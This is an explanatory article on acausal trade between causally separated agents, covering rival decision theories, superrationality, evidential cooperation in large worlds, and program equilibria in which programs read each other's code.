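# Acausal trade between distant agents, and how an agent could find and join a trading network

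## What is acausal trade?

Acausal trade is a proposed form of exchange between agents that cannot communicate or affect each other in any way. Each does something the other values, because it predicts that the other will reciprocate. An agent here is anything that makes choices to pursue goals, such as a person, a civilisation or a computer program. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It remains untested, because neither agent could check that the other had done its part. The encyclopedia entry *Acausal trade* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, accordingly calls it "speculative".

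In ordinary trade, a customer who pays a baker and gets no bread can complain, sue or shop elsewhere. Acausal traders have no reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, as LessWrong's wiki article *Acausal Trade* points out, so they must rely entirely on predicting each other. Ordinary traders predict each other too (the baker bakes in the morning because customers usually come), so what distinguishes acausal trade is the lack of a causal link between the traders.

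Acausal trade differs from altruism in its motive. An altruist helps whether or not any help comes back, while an acausal trader would stop helping if it concluded that the other agent's conduct did not depend on its own. Acausal trade also differs from coincidental benefit. Suppose one civilisation plants forests for its own reasons, and a second civilisation, which it cannot reach, builds towers for its own reasons. If each happens to value what the other makes, both gain, but they have not traded, because each would have done the same had the other been hostile or absent.

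Some writers use the term more narrowly. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reserves "acausal trade" for agents that reach an agreement by simulating each other. He uses "evidential cooperation in large worlds" for cooperation in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. The broad sense covers both, because in each an agent helps based on what it expects the other to do.

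### Two puzzles and three theories of choice

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In a version from the computer scientist Gary Drescher's 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, each player gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore pays a dollar more whatever the other player does, which game theorists call strict dominance. Two players who defect for this reason get $1 each, when they could have had $99 each by cooperating.

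Newcomb's problem involves a chooser and a very reliable predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box or take both. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. The chooser cannot now change the contents, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million.

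The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the two puzzles are the same, because the prisoner's dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In Drescher's version, the other player's move corresponds to an opaque box that holds $99 or nothing, and defecting corresponds to taking an extra dollar.

Three rules for choosing matter in what follows.

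- Causal decision theory is the rule that one should choose by what one's act would cause. Its followers, on the usual reading, take both boxes and defect, because neither the contents of the box nor the other player's move is an effect of what they do.
- Evidential decision theory is the rule that one should choose by what one's act would be evidence for, including the acts of others. Its followers take the opaque box alone, and they cooperate with a player whose reasoning closely resembles their own.
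- Updateless decision theory is the rule that one should follow the policy that looks best from a standpoint before one's own observations. A policy is a complete plan, covering what to do in each situation that might arise.

A variant of Newcomb's problem in Drescher's talk distinguishes evidential from updateless reasoning. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the larger one only if it predicts that the chooser, on seeing the million there, would still leave the $1,000 behind. Someone who already sees the million learns nothing more about the box from their own act, so an evidential reasoner takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so such a reasoner will almost never see a full box. An updateless agent keeps to the policy of leaving the $1,000, and so finds the million in the box. Drescher recommends the same choice, but concedes that it is too counter-intuitive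 for a short talk to establish.

The camps overlap somewhat, since some variants of causal decision theory also prescribe cooperating with an exact copy of oneself, as Treutlein notes. Acausal trade still requires a rule that lets an agent treat another agent's choice as a reason to act, even though its own action doesn't cause that choice. Philosophers still dispute whether any such rule is sound.

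### From a magazine column to a wiki article

The best-known starting point is a column that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote for *Scientific American* in June 1983, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). The column describes two games for twenty players, which are easy to confuse.

In one imaginary game, twenty strangers can each win a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but only if nobody else sends one. If they all reason alike and either all decide to send one or all decide not to, nobody wins. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time, so each player has just under a 2% chance of winning.

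Hofstadter actually ran the other game, writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single letter, C or D, as their move in a Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would have earned $57 in total if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued for C on the grounds that everyone who reasons validly must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 both get 39. If one letter is the rational choice, he argued, all twenty will send it, and each earns more if they all send C than if they all send D. He called a group superrational when its members reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

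Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. The cooperators he quotes had different reasons from his. One flipped a coin, and another did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. The result is weak evidence about whether his argument is valid, because the argument concerns players who can count on one another to follow it. But it does show that picking bright people is not enough to meet that condition. According to a reference entry on superrationality edited by Demski and others, Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. The basic argument is also older than his column, as the researcher Caspar Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017).

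Leslie (1991) was an early writer to apply this idea to a place out of reach. He imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. He could get a bird killed there by throwing a stone at one here, because his double would inevitably do the same. He called this "quasi-causing" to distinguish it from true causation.

Drescher took up the general question in his book *Good and Real* (2006), which tries to reconcile choice and ethics with a deterministic universe. He proposed a "subjunctive means-end relation", which Clark, in a 2006 review of the book, explains as a non-causal link between an act and a state of affairs the agent wants, strong enough to make the act rational. Drescher applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma and derived something close to the golden rule. In the later talk, he extended the idea beyond pairs, arguing that the person I help need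 not be the person who helps me, as long as my decision to help stands in the same position as someone else's decision to help me. He acknowledged that he offered intuitions rather than a formal theory, and that his argument assumed perfectly rational participants who know each other to be rational. He left open whether a weaker version holds among ordinary people.

Fox (2012) wrote the entry *Acausal trade* in March 2012 for the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and other editors have since revised it. Hofstadter and Drescher relied on players that resemble each other, but in the entry's current version, the traders need not be alike or share any goals, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. This allows far more possible partners, but it also makes prediction harder, because an agent can predict its twin by examining itself and needs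 some other method for a stranger.

### What "distant" can mean

Two agents are distant, in the strict sense, when no causal path joins them. The most conservative case is ordinary space beyond the cosmic horizon. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a 2024 explainer that Chi Nguyen co-wrote, points out that the universe's expansion is speeding up, so a traveller who left Earth today at the speed of light would never reach most of the universe. The horizon is standard cosmology. Cosmologists also widely accept that space continues past it, though nobody can observe that region and nobody knows whether it is infinite. We can only infer that someone lives there, and the inference gets stronger the more space there is.

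The case for other quantum branches is weaker. Experiments strongly support the equations of quantum mechanics, but the branches come from the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of those equations. In his interpretation, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches no longer affect one another in practice. Drescher defends this view in his book. Physicists disagree about it, and no experiment has yet distinguished it from all its rivals. Universes wholly separate from ours, perhaps with different physical laws, are even more speculative. Some proposals for them come from physical theories, and others are purely philosophical.

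The case for acausal trade does not need all of these. Oesterheld applies the word "multiverse" to any of them, including a single very large space, since he requires only a great many agents out of reach. LessWrong's article also includes looser cases, such as two agents who do not know where the other is, or two agents where one lives in the other's future. In the latter case, the earlier agent can still affect the later one, but not the reverse.

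### What a trade requires

Each side must give some probability to the other's existence. A scenario may stipulate the partner, but the harder and more interesting case is when an agent has to infer that one exists. LessWrong's article gives two reasons an agent might infer this. People can infer that others like themselves exist because humans tend to be alike, and a very capable machine might infer that other such machines exist because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. Both arguments make it plausible that partners exist, but neither identifies a particular one.

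Each agent must also be able to predict the other's policy, including whether the other's help depends on its own. If one agent is going to defect regardless and the other can foresee this, neither cooperates. A good enough predictor would also foresee an agent backing out at the last moment, which is the usual reply to the suggestion that a clever agent could do so. This reply depends on how good the prediction is, and how two agents could each predict the other is a separate problem.

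Each agent must also be able to do something the other values, and the exchange must leave both better off. According to LessWrong's article, a very weak agent may have nothing to offer that is worth a strong agent's effort. Agents with identical values also have nothing to exchange. In Treutlein's model, an agent that is certain all the others share its values cannot gain from trade. Oesterheld gives an example in which the gains are large. An agent that cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains, so further effort there would gain it 1 unit. The same effort could produce 100 units for agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. Somewhere else, an agent devoted to interesting things has nearly run out of ways to make its world more interesting, but could relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. Each can supply what the other wants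 if it can work out what that is.

Finally, each agent must care about what happens beyond its reach. An agent that values only its own experiences cannot benefit from anything a trading partner does in another galaxy. LessWrong's article responds to doubts about this requirement by arguing that people already care about strangers in distant countries, the long dead, and even a destroyed artefact that may never have existed. These examples show that the attitude is familiar, but not how many agents have it or how heavily they would weigh a distant gain against a loss at home.

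### A worked example

LessWrong's article describes two agents, T and S. T wants time as a resource, and S wants space. As a numerical example, suppose they live in separate regions, each equally likely to be rich in time or in space. An agent can produce 10 units of the value its region favours or 1 unit of the other value.

If each agent serves only its own value, T gets 10 units when its region is rich in time and 1 when it is not, an expected 5.5. The same holds for S. If each instead serves whichever value its region favours, T's own region yields 10 units of T's value half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. S's region also yields an average of 5 for T, so T expects 10 in total. S expects 10 as well, even though neither agent has sent anything to the other.

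The sum leaves out the temptation to cheat. If T served itself everywhere while S still served whatever its region favours, T would keep its own 5.5 and also get 5 from S's region.

| | S serves the favoured value | S serves itself |
|---|---|---|
| T serves the favoured value | T 10, S 10 | T 5, S 10.5 |
| T serves itself | T 10.5, S 5 | T 5.5, S 5.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. T gains half a unit by serving itself, whatever S does, and gains 5 units if S cooperates, whatever T does. A causal decision theorist who treats S's policy as fixed will therefore serve itself. For an agent that takes into account that S's policy may depend on its own, the trade is worthwhile if adopting the cooperative policy raises the probability that S cooperates by more than ten percentage points, since a tenth of 5 units equals the half unit it gives up.

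Whether T accepts the trade also depends on when it chooses. Before T examines its region, agreeing to serve S carries an even chance of losing 1 unit. Once T finds that the region is rich in space, the loss is certain, and an agent that reasons from this later standpoint needs a shift of more than twenty points. An updateless agent chooses its policy from the earlier standpoint and keeps to it, so it can accept trades that it would refuse if it chose after learning about its region.

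These figures assume that T is sure S exists. If T thinks S has only a one in ten chance of existing, the expected value of S's cooperation falls from 5 units to half a unit, and T would at best break even, with perfect dependence between the two.

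## Why would a choice here bear on a choice out of reach?

The most common objection to acausal trade is that an agent gains nothing by helping a distant partner that cannot see what the agent does. The partner acts on its expectation of the agent, and nothing the agent does now can alter that expectation. The partner will therefore help or not help regardless of what the agent does, so the agent might as well keep its resources.

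A defender of acausal trade can grant everything this objection claims about causes. What the defender has to deny is the phrase "whether or not the agent pays", since the trade makes sense only if the partner is more likely to help an agent that pays than one that doesn't. A short formula generalises the calculation for T and S. Let c be the cost of paying, b the benefit received if the partner pays, and p the probability that the partner exists. Let q1 be the probability that the partner pays if the agent pays, and q0 the probability that it pays if the agent does not. An agent that pays expects p × b × q1 − c, and an agent that keeps its resources expects p × b × q0. Paying is therefore worthwhile when

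p × b × (q1 − q0) > c.

Suppose p is 0.1, b is 100 and q1 − q0 is 0.3. The left side is then 3, so the agent should accept any loss below 3. If q1 equals q0, the left side is zero and the agent should give up nothing, even if both are 0.99, because the partner is just as likely to help either way. A partner with q1 at 0.35 and q0 at 0.05 will usually not help, but it is worth accepting a loss for, because its chance of helping is 0.3 higher if the agent does so.

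A related worry is that no choice can raise the total amount of good in reality if physics fixes everything that happens, or if every quantum branch exists anyway. This argument proves too much, because it would also rule out picking up a cup in order to drink. An agent that has not yet decided doesn't know what the total is, and it can still compare what it should expect if it does its part in the trade with what it should expect if it doesn't.

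### How the decision theories read q1 − q0

Causal decision theorists set q1 equal to q0 however alike the two agents are, because the agent's act does not cause the partner's choice, so on their view the objection succeeds. For evidential decision theorists, q1 − q0 measures how much the agent's own payment should raise its confidence that the partner pays. Updateless decision theorists assign the two probabilities to whole policies and evaluate them as of before the agent observes anything, so later news about the partner doesn't remove the difference between them.

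Treutlein also counts functional decision theory among the theories that support cooperating with a copy. Under this newer theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, so the gap between q1 and q0 is large when the partner runs the same procedure. Nobody has settled what the theory implies for procedures that are only similar, which is the case that matters most here.

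Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Each side has examples where the other's theory seems to give the wrong answer, but Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger.

The standard objection to evidential reasoning uses a medical example. Oesterheld discusses a version by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps both groups, but chewers die more often overall because most of them carry the gene.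 An evidential reasoner therefore seems bound to refuse the gum, even though refusing can't change its genes.

Oesterheld has two replies. First, the gene correlates with the choice because it causes it, whereas similar reasoners choose alike because they carry out the same reasoning, and several theories count only the second kind of link. Second, the gene presumably works through a craving. People who have noticed their craving, and who then decide by thinking about the study, learn nothing further about their genes from the decision. Philosophers call this second argument the tickle defence.

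The philosopher Arif Ahmed's case *Betting on the past* poses a problem for causal decision theory. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take the second of two bets. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Causal decision theory appears to recommend the first bet, because it pays $9 more whether or not P is true. But anyone who takes the first bet loses $1, because P is then certain to be false, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some defenders of causal reasoning question whether this is a genuine decision.

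Someone undecided between the theories might lean towards paying. If causal decision theory is right, paying is a mistake that costs c. If evidential decision theory is right and many distant agents reason alike, refusing could lose far more. This argument, the evidentialist's wager, requires a common scale for comparing stakes across theories. It is also uncomfortable for anyone who thinks evidential decision theory is almost certainly false, because their tiny credence in it then determines the choice.

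### If the agent might be the prediction

A causal decision theorist may still have a reason to pay if the partner predicts by simulation. Suppose the partner runs an exact copy of the agent in the agent's situation and helps only if the copy pays. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that the copy must not be able to tell that it is a copy, or the simulation would not serve its purpose. The original therefore cannot tell that it is the original. Since the agent might be the copy, its payment might cause the partner to help, in the ordinary sense of "cause".

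We can use the earlier numbers to calculate how large a cost this could justify. The original exists in any case, but the copy exists only if the partner does, which has probability 0.1. One way to assign probabilities is to weight each by its chance of existing, so the odds of being the copy are 1 to 10. If the agent is the copy, paying brings a benefit of 100 and has no real cost. If it is the original, paying costs c and causes no benefit. The agent should then pay any cost below 10, the same limit that the payment condition gives when q1 is 1 and q0 is 0. A rival method divides the probability of each possible world equally among the instances within it. This lowers the chance of being the copy to 5% and the cost limit to about 5.3.

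The answer depends on an unresolved question about how an agent should reason when it does not know which of several observers it is. A proof covering a general class of such problems shows that, under certain conditions and if the agent has suitable beliefs about which observer it is, the policies causal decision theory allows include the best policy chosen in advance. Treutlein describes the effect as making decision theories "more updateless", because the agent reasons without yet knowing its position.

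The argument works only under two conditions. First, as Oesterheld notes, the copy must care about what the original's world receives, which is plausible for an agent with impartial goals and less so for a selfish one. Second, the partner must predict by running something with a point of view. If it instead forecasts behaviour from general facts, as a person might forecast that a neighbour will decline a bad loan, it doesn't create anyone who could wonder whether they are part of the forecast.

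Causal decision theorists can also find reason to cooperate by committing early. Oesterheld imagines a perfect predictor who announces that it will copy you atom by atom tonight and enter you and your copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma tomorrow. It also leaves you a manual on self-hypnosis. A causal decision theorist should use the manual before the copying to become someone who cooperates, because that will cause every copy to cooperate too. But this reasoning covers only copies and predictions made from the agent after it commits. It gives no reason to cooperate with a civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon whose resemblance to ours doesn't depend on what we do next. Oesterheld thinks a weaker version applies to quantum branches, because they have yet to split from the present.

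### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Simulating a stranger in another universe is hard, and in his 2017 paper Oesterheld looks for the dependence between choices in similar reasoning alone. He adapts Hofstadter's game for twenty players. A player who cooperates gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a player who defects keeps $5. Everyone earns $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Each player knows that the others think about such odd problems in much the same way.

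Cooperation can be worthwhile even if the players are not copies of each other. Cooperating costs a player $5, and each additional cooperator earns it $2. To break even, the player must expect 2.5 more of the other nineteen to cooperate if it cooperates than if it doesn't, an increase of a little over 13 percentage points in each one's probability of cooperating. With only one other player, cooperating would lose money even between perfect copies, because each would give up $5 to gain $2.

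Oesterheld extends the game to cosmology by arguing that a very large universe probably contains enormous numbers of agents who face the same choice between their own goals and those of agents elsewhere. He concedes that most of them have never thought about the matter, and that the dependence between one's own choice and any one of theirs may be slight. But if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, one should expect ten million more cooperators.

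Relying on a small chance that one's choice is evidence about each of many agents differs from betting everything on a tiny chance of a vast reward, as long as the small chances are largely independent. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. But if a single fact, such as whether evidential reasoning is sound, determines whether an agent's choice is evidence about anyone, the large number of agents does not reduce the doubt about that fact.

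Larger numbers also don't make the reward grow without limit, because cooperators have to spread their help around. Oesterheld considers an idealised case where n agents always choose alike. Each can produce some amount for its own goals or give a different amount to each of k others picked at random. If everyone gives, each agent can expect to receive k gifts, however large n is. Giving is worthwhile when k gifts are worth more than what the agent could make for itself. Even if k is 1, an agent should help a stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than the agent gives up, so its own goals get no priority over anyone else's. Oesterheld calls this perfect symmetry unrealistic and offers the case as an illustration.

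Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality. The *Overview* of the subject by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, lists work from 2017 to 2025. CLR published Oesterheld's paper but now describes the topic as "not currently one of our research priorities".

### Treutlein's theorem

Treutlein built a formal model to test whether the idea is coherent. It has many players in separate universes, each unsure of the others' values and circumstances. The usual solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. When each player's total benefit is the sum of its benefits from each universe, every player in a Nash equilibrium serves its own values in its own universe and ignores everyone else's.

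Treutlein therefore uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. This is a joint belief about what all the players will do, in which every action a player might take is the best one given what that action implies about the others. In Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might believe that there is a 99% chance that they both cooperate and a 1% chance that they both defect. A player who cooperates should then expect $99, and a player who defects should expect $1. In the limit, as the 1% shrinks to zero, both players cooperate and neither has a reason to defect.

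The main result is a theorem that any outcome that makes some players better off than a Bayesian Nash equilibrium would, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for players with incomplete information. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule for dividing the gains from a deal, would select one such outcome. So mutually beneficial cooperation between distant agents is at least consistent with each of them choosing well by evidential standards.

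The theorem proves that suitable beliefs exist but gives no reason to think that any actual agents have them. It also covers too many outcomes to predict which one agents would reach. The beliefs matter because a companion result shows that if the players' actions are independent of one another, a dependency equilibrium is just a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and in this model each player then goes back to acting in their own interest.

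Treutlein's model also suggests that the payment condition may overstate the benefit of trading with doubtful partners. In the condition, halving p halves the expected benefit. In one of Treutlein's examples, two kinds of agent choose how much to invest in each other's goals, and the returns grow with the square root of the investment. As each kind's belief in the other falls, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of that belief, because each side expects less and gives less. The gains fall more slowly if the returns are logarithmic.

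### How far the dependence might reach

Trade through evidential cooperation requires partners who want different things but make decisions in similar ways, and a critic can reasonably doubt that many agents meet both conditions. My choice may be strong evidence about what near-copies of me will choose, but they mostly share my goals and have little to trade. It may be almost no evidence about what anyone else will choose. Oesterheld answers that an agent with any goals could follow evidential decision theory, so similar reasoning need not come with similar values. This shows that suitable partners are possible, but not that they are common, and Oesterheld acknowledges that there is no agreed theory of how decisions correlate across different minds.

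How quickly the dependence fades matters more than its overall strength, because an agent that decides to cooperate also influences those who share its values. Suppose there are ten value systems with 1,000 agents each. Each agent can produce 1 unit for its own values, or cooperate and produce 3 units divided equally among all ten, which is 0.3 each. From one agent's perspective, each agent with the same values who switches to cooperation reduces the total produced for those values by 0.7 units, while each agent with different values who switches increases it by 0.3.

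Suppose my cooperating makes every other agent one percentage point more likely to cooperate, so that about ten agents with my values and ninety with other values switch. My values then lose 7.7 units, including my own sacrifice, and gain 27. But if my influence on agents with other values is only a fifth as strong, just eighteen of them switch, and the gain of 5.4 is smaller than the loss. Treutlein's condition for gains from trade similarly compares what an agent gains from other types with what its own type gives up, weighting each by the probability the agent assigns to another player being of that type. Writers sympathetic to evidential cooperation disagree about how strongly humans could influence agents with other values, and there are no relevant measurements.

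The agent's reasons further limit which agents its choice is evidence about. If it cooperates because of an argument about superrationality, its choice is no evidence of what agents who have never heard the argument, or who reject it, will do. Oesterheld gives the example of playing against nineteen people who make fun of superrationality at every opportunity, where cooperating would be fruitless. Similarly, a player called Dennis cannot exempt himself by making it rational for everyone to "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", because others who reason as he does will put their own names in the exception.

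Some agents might even be less likely to cooperate if we do. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, and part of his case is mathematical. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the covariance between two agents measures how much their choices tend to match. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but cannot fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large. This is because two agents who always do the opposite of a third always agree with each other. The bound applies only to the average, so it doesn't settle how any particular agent's choices relate to the others'. Oesterheld is also unsure whether the larger argument he builds on it works.

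Learning what other players will do can also remove the dependence between your choice and theirs. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting players tells you that eighteen of your nineteen fellow players will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so q1 and q0 are nearly equal and you may as well defect. The postal worker tells every player something similar, and nearly all of them defect. Each player would like to have the information, but they would all do better if nobody had it. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing any prediction, which an updateless agent has in effect already done. This helps only if the players' choices depended on one another at that earlier point.

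Self-knowledge can also weaken the reason to trade. Suppose two agents share a generous temperament but not much else. Once one of them notices its own temperament, it already has reason to expect generosity from the other, and actually cooperating adds little evidence. The tickle defence, which lets an evidential reasoner chew gum, therefore also takes away its reason to cooperate. This is less of a problem for exact copies in identical situations, because if one changed its mind at the last minute, the other would too. An agent that is completely certain it will cooperate also can't work out what to expect if it defects, because a probability conditional on an event with probability zero is undefined. This is why the probability of mutual defection in the dependency equilibrium example has to approach zero rather than start there.

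### Dependence in one direction and in both

The postal worker informs every player, but one distant agent may know much more about another than the other knows about it. In a 2026 online discussion, a defender of acausal trade imagined a student of history who learns of a lost civilisation that cared about having apples in particular places and would make charitable donations in exchange. The student concludes that the civilisation's descendants probably survive and would still honour the bargain, and so puts an apple in the right spot. A commenter replied that this trade is acausal in only one direction. The descendants will presumably check for the apple, so it causes the donation in the ordinary way, and only the student's knowledge of the deal is unusual. If neither side can ever check, the apple makes no difference to the donation unless the descendants' prediction somehow depends on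 what the student really does. The commenter had no objection to the one-way case but remained unsure about the two-way case.

The commenter is right about the student, for whom q1 − q0 is an ordinary causal quantity that even a causal decision theorist can accept. The descendants' position is harder, because by the time they see the apple they already have what they wanted, and donating cannot bring it about. They need a reason like the one for leaving the $1,000 in Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, namely that the student placed the apple because they are the kind of agents who donate. One-way contact therefore solves the problem for the agent that others can observe, but not for the observer.

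Differences in knowledge can make dependence one-way even without contact. A far more capable agent might have already worked out what humans will do. It would then treat our choice as settled and, unless it is updateless, see no reason to give anything in return. We, knowing less, might still regard its choice as depending on ours. Statistical correlation is symmetric, but q1 and q0 depend on what an agent knows, so the gap between them can be wide for one agent and zero for the other.

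Agents can sometimes cooperate even when the links between their choices run only one way. Suppose A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, with no links the other way. A does better to help C, the agent whose choice is evidence about A's own, than to help B, the agent A influences. If B reasons the same way as A, B helps A. If each instead helped the agent it influences, B's help would go to C, and A would gain nothing from its influence over B. This cooperation works in a toy case where all three understand the arrangement, and it shows that the agent worth helping may be one the helper has no influence over.

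Agents too different to rely on similarity would need their choices to depend on each other in some other way. Oesterheld describes the usual proposal, in which each agent models the other and adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. Each then has to know what the other will do before it can decide.

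## How can two agents predict each other without an endless regress?

Suppose agent A will cooperate if and only if agent B will, and A finds out what B will do by simulating it. If B uses the same method, A's simulation of B has to contain a simulation of A, which has to contain another simulation of B, and so on. Neither agent ever acts, because each simulation has to wait for the one inside it to finish. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Critch (2023) finds this regress in the usual stories about acausal trade, where humanity simulates an alien civilisation that is simulating humanity.

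More computing power would not fix the regress. If A copies B and B copies A, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their rules. A solution therefore has to make the calculation stop, and stop at cooperation. Most known solutions are theorems about computer programs, while the shared contract is still an informal argument.

### Programs that read each other's code

The theorems mostly concern program games, in which each player submits a computer program to move on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but the setting itself dates from around 1984. Oesterheld says in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that later authors reinvented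 it about three times.

The early papers all describe the same program, now nicknamed CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This avoids a regress because comparing two texts doesn't require predicting what the opponent will do. In Drescher's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two CliqueBots earn $99 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot earns at most $1.

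Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. Programs that compare code can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The theorem applies far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't single out the good outcomes. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

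CliqueBot is also fragile. Two CliqueBots defect on each other if one copy has an extra space or a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but distant agents would have to arrive independently at the same program, character for character. Only near-duplicates, who have little to trade, are likely to do that.

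Later researchers have therefore looked for "robust" programs, which respond to what the opponent does rather than to how its code is written. Oesterheld admits that robustness is an intuition without a formal definition, and recalls a game theorist who thought it strange that there wasn't one.

### Ending the simulation by chance

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move.

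Suppose two players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second program, which follows the same rule, and so on. Counting the real program as the first level, the chain has an average of 1/ε, or 20, levels. It goes past 100 levels only about 0.6% of the time. Once a program cooperates outright, each program above it copies that move in turn, so the two real programs always cooperate.

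The small chance of cooperating outright ends the chain and also determines the result. If the programs instead defected outright with probability ε and otherwise copied, the chain would end just as quickly, but both would always defect.

A player who always defects gains little against this program. In Drescher's version, such a player gets $100 in the 5% of cases where the program cooperates outright and $1 the rest of the time, an average of $5.95. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. The program also has the practical advantage that it only needs to run the opponent's code, not understand it.

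With three players, the method may never stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers programs that act outright with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the other players. With ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the chance that the process ever stops is only about 5%.

One remedy is for each program to start by drawing a random number of rounds. It then simulates the other programs, giving them random numbers that place them at earlier rounds than its own, which limits the nesting. These programs are certain to stop, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse results.

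How much these programs can achieve depends on whether they share a stream of random numbers. If they do, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's. If each program has only its own random numbers, no method based purely on simulation can match Tennenholtz's theorem. Their counterexample has three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, and if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. A program can detect only defections in rounds earlier than its own. A pirate can therefore choose to defect only when it draws a late round, since the others will often have drawn rounds too early to notice. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of drawing rounds deters all three pirates.

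Distant agents have no obvious shared source of randomness, but they may not need one. Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for players who each use separate random numbers, provided each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. Treutlein's basic model, in which benefits add up across universes, has this form.

### Proof instead of simulation

A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, a defector can never exploit it. But FairBot seems to face an endless regress when it plays against itself, because to prove that its opponent cooperates, it would have to prove that the opponent finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, and so on.

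A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this. It says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though trusting its own proofs would seem to require the conditional for every P. For example, suppose P is "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would in effect prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

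Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. This follows from FairBot's code, so the proof system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

This argument assumes that FairBot can search for a proof forever. In a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources. He also proved that agents using proofs of limited length can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma without ever cooperating with a defector. The agents cooperate as long as the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues explain that this is surprising because one would expect the proof to spell out that A proves that B proves that A proves, without end, which would not fit into any fixed number of symbols.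 Duclaux and colleagues have confirmed the result in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof.

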